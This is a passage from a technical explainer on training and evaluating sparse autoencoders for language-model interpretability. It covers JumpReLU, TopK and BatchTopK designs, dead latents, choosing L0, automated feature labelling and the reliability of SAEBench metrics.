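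The first factor is 1 or 0. Both factors use the same detection vector $w_i$, with separate biases and a scale $s_i$, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

The gate is hard to train because its step function is flat everywhere except at the jump from 0 to 1, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's score, before the step function. They also add a third loss term, which penalises the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the input from these same positive scores. Without that term, the L1 penalty would tend to push the gates shut. The copy is frozen so that the penalised scores can't distort the dictionary, and unfreezing it made the results worse.

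Running the decoder twice raises the computation in each training update by 50%, but total training time usually grows by much less because much of it is spent generating or loading activations. With the Gated autoencoders, $\gamma$ was close to 1, and at many sites in models of up to 7 billion parameters they needed about half as many active latents as ordinary autoencoders for a comparable reconstruction. The ordinary autoencoders were given 50% more latents so that both kinds used similar computation in training. In a small blind study, raters found latents from the two kinds of autoencoder about equally interpretable.

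Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, reached a similar result more simply. They kept a single encoder and gave each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Their JumpReLU function sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. Suppose a latent scores about 0.3 on tokens where its feature is absent and 2 where it is present. A plain ReLU passes the false 0.3 through. Lowering the bias by 0.3 would remove it but also reduce the 2 to 1.7. A threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to zero and keeps the 2.

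With a threshold available, they could drop the L1 penalty and penalise the number of active latents itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

Here $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of latents with nonzero activity. An active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss whether its activity is 0.6 or 6, so there is no pressure to shrink that activity.

The count doesn't change when a threshold moves slightly, unless a score lies exactly at the threshold, so the gradient on any one token is again zero. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly. Raising a threshold a little switches the latent off on the few tokens whose scores lie just above it. This lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ on each of those tokens but usually adds some reconstruction error. The training procedure estimates the net effect from tokens whose scores fall within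 a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. A width of 0.001 worked well across models and sites once the activations had a mean squared value of 1.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations better than Gated ones at the same L0, and at least as well as TopK ones. Each training step also took less compute. However, JumpReLU adds two settings, the window width and the starting threshold, and gives less control over L0. A researcher who wants an L0 of 50 may have to train with several values of $\lambda$, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that researchers can target a chosen L0 by modifying the penalty.

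### TopK and BatchTopK

The TopK autoencoder avoids that search. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) compute every latent's score as usual, keep the $k$ largest, set the rest to zero, and minimise only the reconstruction error. This fixes L0 at $k$ and removes the penalty that causes shrinkage.

They checked this by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then finding the strengths that would minimise the error. In ReLU autoencoders these strengths were higher on average than the encoder's, as the derivation above predicts, but in TopK autoencoders they were not. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, which agrees with the rescaling experiment on Gated autoencoders.

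TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, however much or little information its activation holds, a drawback that Gao and colleagues pointed out. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) fix only the average number of latents per token at $k$. They pool all the scores from a batch of $n$ tokens and keep the $n \times k$ largest. The table shows both rules for two tokens, five latents and $k = 2$.

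| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | latents 2, 4 | latents 2, 4, 5 |
| Token B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | latents 1, 3 | latent 1 |

TopK takes two latents from each row, so it discards a score of 2.5 on token A and keeps one of 0.4 on token B. BatchTopK takes the four largest of the ten scores, which are 5.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 1.5. The average is still two latents per token.

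This rule can't be used unchanged after training, because the latents active on a token would depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest score kept in each batch (1.5 in the example) over many batches and use the result as a fixed threshold. The finished autoencoder is a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold shared by all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same procedure, which has become common.

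BatchTopK used the added flexibility on GPT-2 Small, where the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts came from the token that marks the start of a text, whose activation carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, though Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether its latents were as easy to interpret. Its results against JumpReLU were mixed on Gemma 2 2B.

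Autoencoders trained with a fixed $k$ also adapt to that value. When Gao and colleagues let a trained TopK autoencoder use more active latents than in training, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became substantially worse. Adding a second loss term computed with $4k$ active latents solved this but made reconstruction slightly less accurate at the original $k$.

### Dead latents

A latent that never activates gets no gradient, so training leaves its decoder direction and detection vector unchanged. The gradient for the decoder direction is proportional to the latent's activity, which is zero. The gradient for the detection vector passes through the ReLU, whose slope is zero because the latent's score is negative on every token. A change in the shared background $b_{\text{dec}}$ may raise the score above zero, but training does not optimize for this. The same applies in a TopK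 autoencoder to a latent that is never among the $k$ largest.

Dead latents become more common as the dictionary grows. In a TopK autoencoder with 2 million latents and a $k$ of 32, the average latent is active about once in 65,000 tokens, so many latents get few updates from the start. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the latents in a dictionary of that size for GPT-2 Small were dead when they took no countermeasures. They also report that Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3, of which only 12 million were alive. The other 22 million used computing time without contributing to the reconstruction.

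Researchers find dead latents by counting how often each latent activates over a large sample. A common rule, which Gao and colleagues took from Templeton and colleagues, treats a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. This rule doesn't distinguish useless latents from latents for very rare concepts. A latent that correctly activated for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would nearly always count as dead.

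The first widely used repair was resampling, which pauses training at intervals to give dead latents new weights. Bricken and colleagues pointed the new weights towards activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a study of a model that generates molecules, uses a typical cautious schedule. It trains a dictionary of 1,024 latents for 50 passes through the data. Every ten passes from the 20th on, it resamples latents that were inactive during the previous pass, up to 2% of the dictionary at a time. Researchers have to choose such a schedule, and latents resampled late in training have little time left to learn.

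Gao and colleagues relied on two other measures. The first was to initialize each latent's detection vector parallel to its decoder direction, then let the two diverge during training. A latent therefore begins by responding to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. This initialization requires no extra computation, and it also lowered the reconstruction error substantially.

The second measure is an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a gradient. At each step, the procedure works as follows:

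1. Compute the ordinary reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the remaining error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Among the latents currently marked as dead, pick those with the highest scores, typically 512 of them.
3. Use only these latents to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error.
4. Add $\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$ to the loss, multiplied by a small constant such as 1/32.

Dead latents learn to supply what the live ones are missing, until they score high enough to be selected normally. This adds about 10% to the computation. With both measures, only 7% of the latents, though still more than a million, were dead in the largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, which had 16 million latents for GPT-4.

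The auxiliary loss remains in use, but definitions of "dead" vary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to latents inactive for 100 training steps on GPT-2 and for 1,000 steps on the larger Mistral model. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents without any such loss. A later Anthropic recipe for JumpReLU autoencoders adds a term that penalises a dead latent in proportion to how far its score falls below its threshold.

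Dead latents can still return when L0 is very low. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features are known. At an L0 of 15, dead latents increased in BatchTopK autoencoders despite the auxiliary loss, and increased more in Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn several nested dictionaries at once. Most of these latents still activated occasionally, but far less often than the cutoff required. Training had apparently settled on a poor solution that the auxiliary loss could not correct. A version of the loss adapted to the nested dictionaries helped.

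### Latents that are active too often

The opposite problem is a latent that is active on a large share of tokens. In *Jumping Ahead*, both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did. Even at the highest L0 tested, these dense latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000, or fewer than 80 latents. But because each is active on over 10% of tokens, 70 of them would account for at least 7 of the latents active on an average token, out of a total below 100.

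Some evidence suggests that dense latents are defects. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they tended to be harder to interpret than other latents and almost disappeared when L0 was low. Gao and colleagues found that dense latents became more common when they raised $k$ to 512 in GPT-2 Small, whose activations have only 768 dimensions. The latents also became worse at matching known concepts, and ablating one affected a wider range of output tokens. With so many latents available per token, an autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well without finding any sparse structure in it.

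But some properties of text really are common. A model may well represent whether a token is a noun, or whether the text is in English, and a latent that correctly tracked either would be active on far more than 10% of tokens. In experiments on artificial data in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), an autoencoder with the right L0 exactly learned the most frequent feature, which was present in 34.5% of the examples. *Jumping Ahead* also raises the possibility that, without dense latents, JumpReLU reconstructions would be no better than Gated ones, which suggests that these latents carry some information the others do not.

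High frequency alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a latent. A better test is whether its activity follows some property of the text on tokens that weren't used to select it, and whether a similar latent appears when the autoencoder is retrained. Nobody has shown by such tests that dense latents in language models are mostly artefacts, but their low interpretability is a good reason to inspect them before using them in an explanation. Checking L0 also helps, because too high a value makes latents activate on tokens where their feature is absent.

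### Choosing L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the number of features actually active on an average token, and that dictionaries trained below it are systematically wrong. Researchers had long treated the choice of L0 as a matter of preference. Lower values give shorter descriptions of each activation and higher values give more accurate ones, so papers compared designs by plotting L0 against accuracy.

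Their smallest example has two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. The first is present alone in 40% of cases, both are present in another 40%, and neither is present in the remaining 20%. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one at a time.

| Direction of the latent in use | Error when only feature 1 is present | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
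| Feature 1 alone (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| 0.6 of feature 1 plus 0.4 of feature 2, rescaled to length one | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.15 |

The mixed direction is never exact, but its average error is less than half that of the correct direction, which loses the second feature entirely whenever both are present. Training therefore leads to the mixture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this result for TopK autoencoders with tied weights and features at right angles. If some activations contain more than $k$ features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss, so gradient descent moves away from it even when training starts there.

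Which features get mixed depends on which ones occur together. In a second experiment, five features were each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first was positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five. Another, which started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8, mixed some of the first feature into the latents for the other four. When the correlation was negative, it mixed in a negative amount. In a language model, most topics exclude most others, so a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

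A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 18, the autoencoder learned some bad mixtures but still got many features right. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Yet the trained autoencoder's squared error at that L0 was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had built from the true features. The correct dictionary would therefore have looked worse on the usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction error. This is a serious problem for papers that recommend a design based on such plots at low L0.

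In a real model nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign. If many latents contain a bit of the same common feature, their directions become more alike. They therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions in the dictionary:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos(d_i, d_j) \right|$$

On the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing results across more than 100 tasks were also best around this L0. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept from only a few latents.

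Most public autoencoders have an L0 well below that. Those that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on Neuronpedia were mostly under 100, and the advice published with Gemma Scope 2 is to use 30 to 60. These figures are not directly comparable, because the right L0 depends on the model, layer and dictionary width. For example, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained only 25 latents on their 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6.

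Their case against a low L0 is strong where its assumptions hold, but it does not prove that 200 is the true number of features per token in Gemma 2 2B. The similarity measure was nearly flat in one layer over a wide range of L0 above the sharp rise, and it agreed less with the probing results at high L0. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 improved the latents' match to known concepts up to a point, but made the latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. Setting L0 too high can also be the worse mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test by Chen and colleagues with 128 artificial features, in which TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of the features at a $k$ of 20 but only 23.4% at 50.

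The practical approach is to train several autoencoders over a range of L0, discard those whose L0 is below the sharp rise in similarity, and choose among the rest with a test close to the intended use. This takes one training run per value. If L0 changes during a run, it is better to start too high than too low. On the artificial data with a true L0 of 11, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still led to the correct features, whereas raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents permanently wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on artificial data but took a lot of tuning on language models.

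The choice of L0 matters somewhat less for JumpReLU autoencoders. On the artificial data, a wide range of penalties $\lambda$ gave an L0 close to the true one, and on Gemma 2 2B these autoencoders kept more of their probing accuracy at high L0 than BatchTopK ones did. This is probably because each latent has its own threshold. A single shared threshold can make L0 too high for some latents and too low for others at the same time, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this in a BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 750.

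### Training for robustness

Even with a sensible L0, training rewards any shortcut that exploits which words tend to appear together. One result is absorption, in which a latent for a specific case partly replaces a more general one. Another is that classifiers trained on latents often do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the text instead of the autoencoder. Before the language model reads a passage, they give each token a 30% chance of being replaced with "...". They then train the autoencoder on the resulting activations with the usual loss. The replacements break up familiar word combinations, so a latent that depends on one such combination becomes less useful for reconstruction. The method works with any of the designs above and adds almost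 no computation.

They tested it on Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents, for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 20, a score for freedom from absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma. On eight datasets that differed from the classifiers' training data, the average area under the ROC curve rose by 1.5 and 2.4 points, though it stayed below that of classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Reconstruction on Pythia became slightly worse, with variance explained falling from 72.2% to 71.3%. Masking half the tokens reduced absorption further but lowered variance explained to 69.5%.

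The gains were less consistent at higher L0. On Gemma, masking made absorption slightly worse at L0 values of 80 and 160, and the sparse probing results were mixed. The paper's main tables give one value per setting with no spread across training runs, so differences of about a point may be noise. Masking may also partly compensate for an L0 that is too low, since it reduced absorption most at an L0 of 20. Testing masking at the L0 that the similarity measure recommends for a dictionary of this width could separate the two explanations.

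Another approach is Group Bias Adaptation, the method Chen and colleagues were testing on the 128 artificial features. It adjusts latents so that different groups activate at different preset frequencies. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, it recovered every feature when the presets covered the true range of frequencies, but only 3.9% of features when the presets did not. The method removes the need to choose a single $k$, but a researcher has to know roughly how common the model's features are, which is just as hard to find out.

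| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructions are too small ($\gamma$ below 1) | The L1 penalty lowers every activity | Gated, JumpReLU, TopK or BatchTopK |
| Many latents are inactive over 10 million tokens | Latents that never activate get no gradient | Parallel starting weights, auxiliary loss, resampling |
| Dead latents return despite the auxiliary loss | L0 is very low | Raise L0, or adapt the auxiliary loss to the design |
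| Some latents are active on over 10% of tokens | A common feature, or an L0 that is too high | Inspect each one, and compare with a lower L0 |
| Directions become more alike as L0 falls | L0 is too low, so latents mix correlated features | Retrain with a higher L0, approached from above |
| Probing gets worse as L0 rises | L0 is too high for at least some latents | Lower L0, or use JumpReLU's separate thresholds |
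| Classifiers on latents fail on new kinds of text | Latents depend on familiar word combinations | Try masking, and check the loss in variance explained |

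## Labelling the features and testing the dictionary

Training a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of unlabelled latents. Researchers must then work out what each latent responds to and test whether the dictionary as a whole is any good. Both tasks are hard because nobody has a list of the language model's real features to compare with. Several standard tests also give fairly high scores to autoencoders in which half the weights are random.

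### Reading a latent by hand

To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the language model and the autoencoder, record where the latent is active, and sort those examples by how active it is. The top 20 or so often suggest a meaning at once, but they can mislead. A latent that is most active on "Paris" might also be weakly active on every other capital city, or on unrelated words, and the top examples would show neither. So researchers also read random examples where the latent is only weakly active.

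The tokens that a latent promotes give a separate clue. Multiplying the latent's direction $d_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the latent raises the logits of the tokens with the highest numbers. For autoencoders trained on the heads' outputs before their output matrix $W_O$, like those of Kissane and colleagues, the product is $W_U W_O d_i$. Both products only approximate the latent's effect on the logits, because they leave out whatever later layers do with the direction.

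Kissane and colleagues used both kinds of evidence to judge 30 randomly chosen latents from each of their autoencoders, excluding dead ones. They set a high bar, requiring, for example, a clear pattern in all of the 20 strongest examples and in the weaker ones. By this standard, 80% of the latents for GPT-2 Small were interpretable, ranging from 60% to 97% across layers. With only 30 latents in each sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% layer runs from 41% to 77%. The two raters, who also co-wrote the paper, warned that they might have been overconfident about some latents and missed abstract patterns in others.

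### Specificity and sensitivity

A label can be wrong because the latent isn't specific to the labelled pattern and is also active elsewhere, or because it isn't sensitive to every case of the pattern and misses some. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues tested both specificity and sensitivity for a latent they had labelled "'board' is next by induction".

When a text contains "blackboard" and later "black" again, an induction head raises the logit of "board", and this latent is active on the second "black". The same happens when any other token that came just before "board" earlier in the text appears again. The pattern is exact enough for a short program to flag every matching position, so the researchers could compare the program's flags with the latent's activity.

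Strong activations were highly specific to the pattern, but many weak ones occurred at positions the program had not flagged. Kissane and colleagues give three ordinary explanations. The program missed some looser cases of the pattern. The dictionary had only about 16,000 latents for a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, so features without their own latent may appear as weak activity in several others. Interference between overlapping directions would also produce some weak activity. To measure sensitivity, they counted the positions where the program flagged the pattern but the latent was inactive, and found 68 in a million tokens. They read all 68 and found that "board" was clearly the wrong continuation in each, often because a stronger repetition pointed to a different token.

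They also tested two broader labels. If the latent tracked induction in general, it would be active throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it was active only where "board" came next. If it tracked any confident prediction of "board", it would be active at the end of "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it became active there only after they added a "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. The latent's effect on the output also fits the original label. It promotes "board" more than any other token, and when they ablated it over 10 million tokens, 82% of the total increase in the model's loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

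### Letting a language model write and grade the label

All that work went into one latent out of about 16,000, and few labels are exact enough to turn into a program. For whole dictionaries, researchers use language models to write and test the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and many later studies use it.

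They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and recorded every latent's activity. For each latent, they gave an "explainer" model (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the latent was active. They marked the active tokens, listed their strengths, and asked for a short description of the pattern. A "scorer" model then used the description to predict the latent's behaviour on other snippets. Because the snippets were short, latents that depend on longer passages probably get poor labels. Rare latents may get no label. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the sample.

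The scorer's task can take several forms. The oldest and most expensive is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023. The table lists costs for a Llama 3.1 70B scorer at the prices of the time, and its last column gives the rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | What the scorer has to do | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
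|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the latent is on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Pick out the texts that activate the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Pick out the texts in which the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |

Writing the labels cost about $200 per million latents, and even scoring them by detection cost about 30 times as much. A cheaper score, which uses a small embedding model to compare the label with each text, cost about $500 per million latents, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32.

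Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. For example, an explainer might label a latent "the word 'the'" when the latent is active on "the" only in legal documents. This label scores well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but badly on detection because nearly every text contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

The choice of examples also affects the labels. Labels written from only the strongest examples were concise and specific, and the scorer rarely applied them to texts that didn't activate the latent, but they missed many texts in which it was weakly active. Labels written from examples across the whole activity range covered more of the latent's activity and scored better on average, though some were too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues could see this trade-off only because their test set had ten texts from each tenth of the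 activity range. Much of the earlier work tested only on the strongest activations, where the narrow labels would have looked fine.

Some latents clearly affect the text the model produces, even though the text that activates them has no obvious pattern. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, yet its label's detection score was only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues proposed an intervention score. They alter the latent's activity while the model writes, then measure how much more plausible the scorer rates the label given the altered text than given normal text. Latents with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to have higher intervention scores. A low detection or fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless.

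*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that pipeline choices cause most of the variance in these scores. The difference between a score of 0.85 in one paper and 0.80 in another may therefore come from a different explainer, scorer or set of test texts rather than a better dictionary.

### What a score leaves open

A low score may mean that the latent has no coherent meaning, or that it has one and the explainer missed it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual tool for telling these cases apart. The tool collects labels from three explainers and scores from three metrics, and shows where they agree. A human reviewer then sorts the latents. Some have good labels. Others have a pattern that the explainers missed, either a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, or a shared topic or tone. Some latents are active on texts with nothing in common, and some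 pairs of latents divide a single concept arbitrarily. A classifier trained on the reviewer's decisions extends them to the rest of the dictionary. Three experts used the system on 16,384 latents. Because the explainers are all language models and may share blind spots, Kim and colleagues do not rely only on agreement between labels.

High scores can also mislead, because the usual test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, and real text doesn't. Suppose a latent is active in 100 of 100,000 texts. Using the label, a scorer picks 90 of these, but also 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998 texts. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 94%. In the full collection, only 90 of the 2,088 texts it picks activate the latent, or about 4%. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, credits Ma and colleagues with identifying this bias. Their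 remedy is to include non-activating texts that are similar in meaning to the activating ones.

McCann is concerned that a label can be accurate and still fail to identify a latent, because it fits many others equally well. The evidence comes from 722 latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand for a study of circuits. These latents have only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the latents share a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 latents. If every label were unique, reading one would supply $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information, enough to single out one latent. The actual labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice between about seven latents.

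Detection scoring can't reveal this because it compares texts that activate a latent with texts that don't, and the label "plural nouns" could pass that test for all 101 latents. McCann proposes a discrimination score for pairs of similar latents, in which the scorer has to tell texts that activate only the first latent from texts that activate only the second. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. This method needs roughly 32 times as many scorer calls as ordinary detection, and McCann did not run it.

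Some of these collisions are harmless. More than half of the reused labels occur in more than one layer, and a model that carries "plural noun" forward through its layers should have a latent for it in each layer's dictionary. Repeats within one dictionary are more of a problem. Ten latents at one site are all labelled "she". The labels are also mostly about grammar, which probably makes repeats more common than in a random sample. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, but the study did not examine any.

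Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. A label has weak support if it fits a few chosen examples, and moderate support if it predicts activity on unseen texts. Strong support requires testing the label on difficult counterexamples and showing that it distinguishes the latent from similar ones. By that standard, most labels in public collections have moderate support at best, because their pipelines test them against random texts.

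### How much the reconstruction preserves

Labels describe latents one at a time. A test of the whole dictionary has to start with how much of each activation the latents reproduce between them. The most direct measure is explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always outputs the average scores 0. This measure is sensitive to massive activations. It also treats all errors of the same size alike, even though the language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others.

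Loss recovered measures the damage to the model's predictions instead. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over many tokens. Researchers measure it three times: with the model intact, with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in place of the activation. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{autoencoder}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

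If a model has a loss of 3.0 when intact, 3.3 with the autoencoder and 5.0 with zeros, the autoencoder recovers (5.0 − 3.3) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 85%. At a site where zeros do more harm and raise the loss to 10.0, the same 3.3 would give (10.0 − 3.3) / (10.0 − 3.0), or about 96%. Yet the autoencoder harms the model's predictions equally in both cases, lowering the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) by about a quarter, from 5.0% to 3.7%.

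Percentages from different sites are hard to compare because setting activations to zero does more damage at some sites than at others. In the residual stream it removes everything that earlier layers have computed, while in one attention layer's output it removes only that layer's contribution. Kissane and colleagues therefore expect residual-stream autoencoders to have much higher percentages even when they harm the model's performance more, and recommend publishing the raw losses too. They also mention mean ablation as a less harsh baseline.

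Sparsity and reconstruction scores cannot show that the latents are meaningful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could have a separate latent for every activation it meets. It would be as sparse as possible and reconstruct everything perfectly, but it would amount to a lookup table. They regard a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

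### SAEBench

To broaden the evidence, Karvonen and colleagues assembled eight tests in four groups.

| Group | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well a classifier recognises a concept, such as a profession, from one, two or five latents |
| Concept detection | Absorption | How far other latents have taken over cases that a general latent should cover |
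| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well machine-written labels predict which texts activate a latent |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstructions |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, but not others, such as its language |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and spares other subjects |
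| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a biased classifier from using gender to predict profession |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and no other |

RAVEL is one such test. It learns which latent values to copy from the activation for the token "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris", then puts the decoded result back into the running model. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak the language" with "French". The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often unintended changes are avoided.

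Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and put them through the tests. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than rival designs but did best on five of the eight tests at an L0 between 40 and 200. Their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. A comparison of reconstruction alone would have ranked them too low. (On several of the tasks, methods without an autoencoder did better than any of the dictionaries.)

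### An audit of the benchmark

Several papers now support a new design with a small gain on one or two of these tests, so the tests' reliability matters. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of them. These include sae-probes, a later addition that runs sparse probing on 113 datasets instead of 5. The audit leaves out unlearning, which requires chat models, and absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault.

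Chanin first measured noise by running each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with different random seeds, so any variation in the scores came from the test. The last column of the table shows the smallest difference between two autoencoders' scores, with one run each, that is reliable at the 95% level. This threshold is about 3.9 times the standard deviation.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
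|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. On original sparse probing, two designs must differ by at least 3.5 percentage points of accuracy to be told apart from a single run of each.

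The next check used autoencoders saved at many points during training, because a good test should not score a less trained one higher. When the tests removed 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. With the standard 10 latents, SCR fell for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin also trained four close variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence. Four were plain reconstruction measures, and the others were RAVEL's overall score and sae-probes with one or five latents. On several SCR and TPP settings, a different variant scored best for each of the three random starts.

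For the last check, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench* and compared each test's ranking with the real quality of the dictionaries. Sparse probing did reasonably well, with a rank correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with how closely the directions matched the true features, for concepts that the dictionary should have covered. But when the probe used 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder was over 99% accurate on single features, regardless of how well its directions matched, so the test could no longer distinguish good dictionaries from better ones. TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of −0.03. SCR's correlation fell from 0.65 when removing 10 latents to −0.64 when removing 500. At the standard setting, SCR also ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

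Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and trusts sae-probes most because it uses many datasets and tunes each classifier by cross-validation. The case against SCR and TPP is strong, since averaging more runs can't fix a test that marks down a perfect answer. The case for the other tests is more limited, because labelling needs real language and RAVEL needs a real model, so neither could be checked against known features. The training checks also used only one language model, Gemma 2 2B.

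### Autoencoders for random transformers

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, and one way to check is a null test, which applies the whole method to a system where there is nothing to discover. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, in one version keeping the trained token embeddings, and also used the models' original weights from before training. They then trained TopK autoencoders on each version's residual stream and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 latents from each autoencoder.

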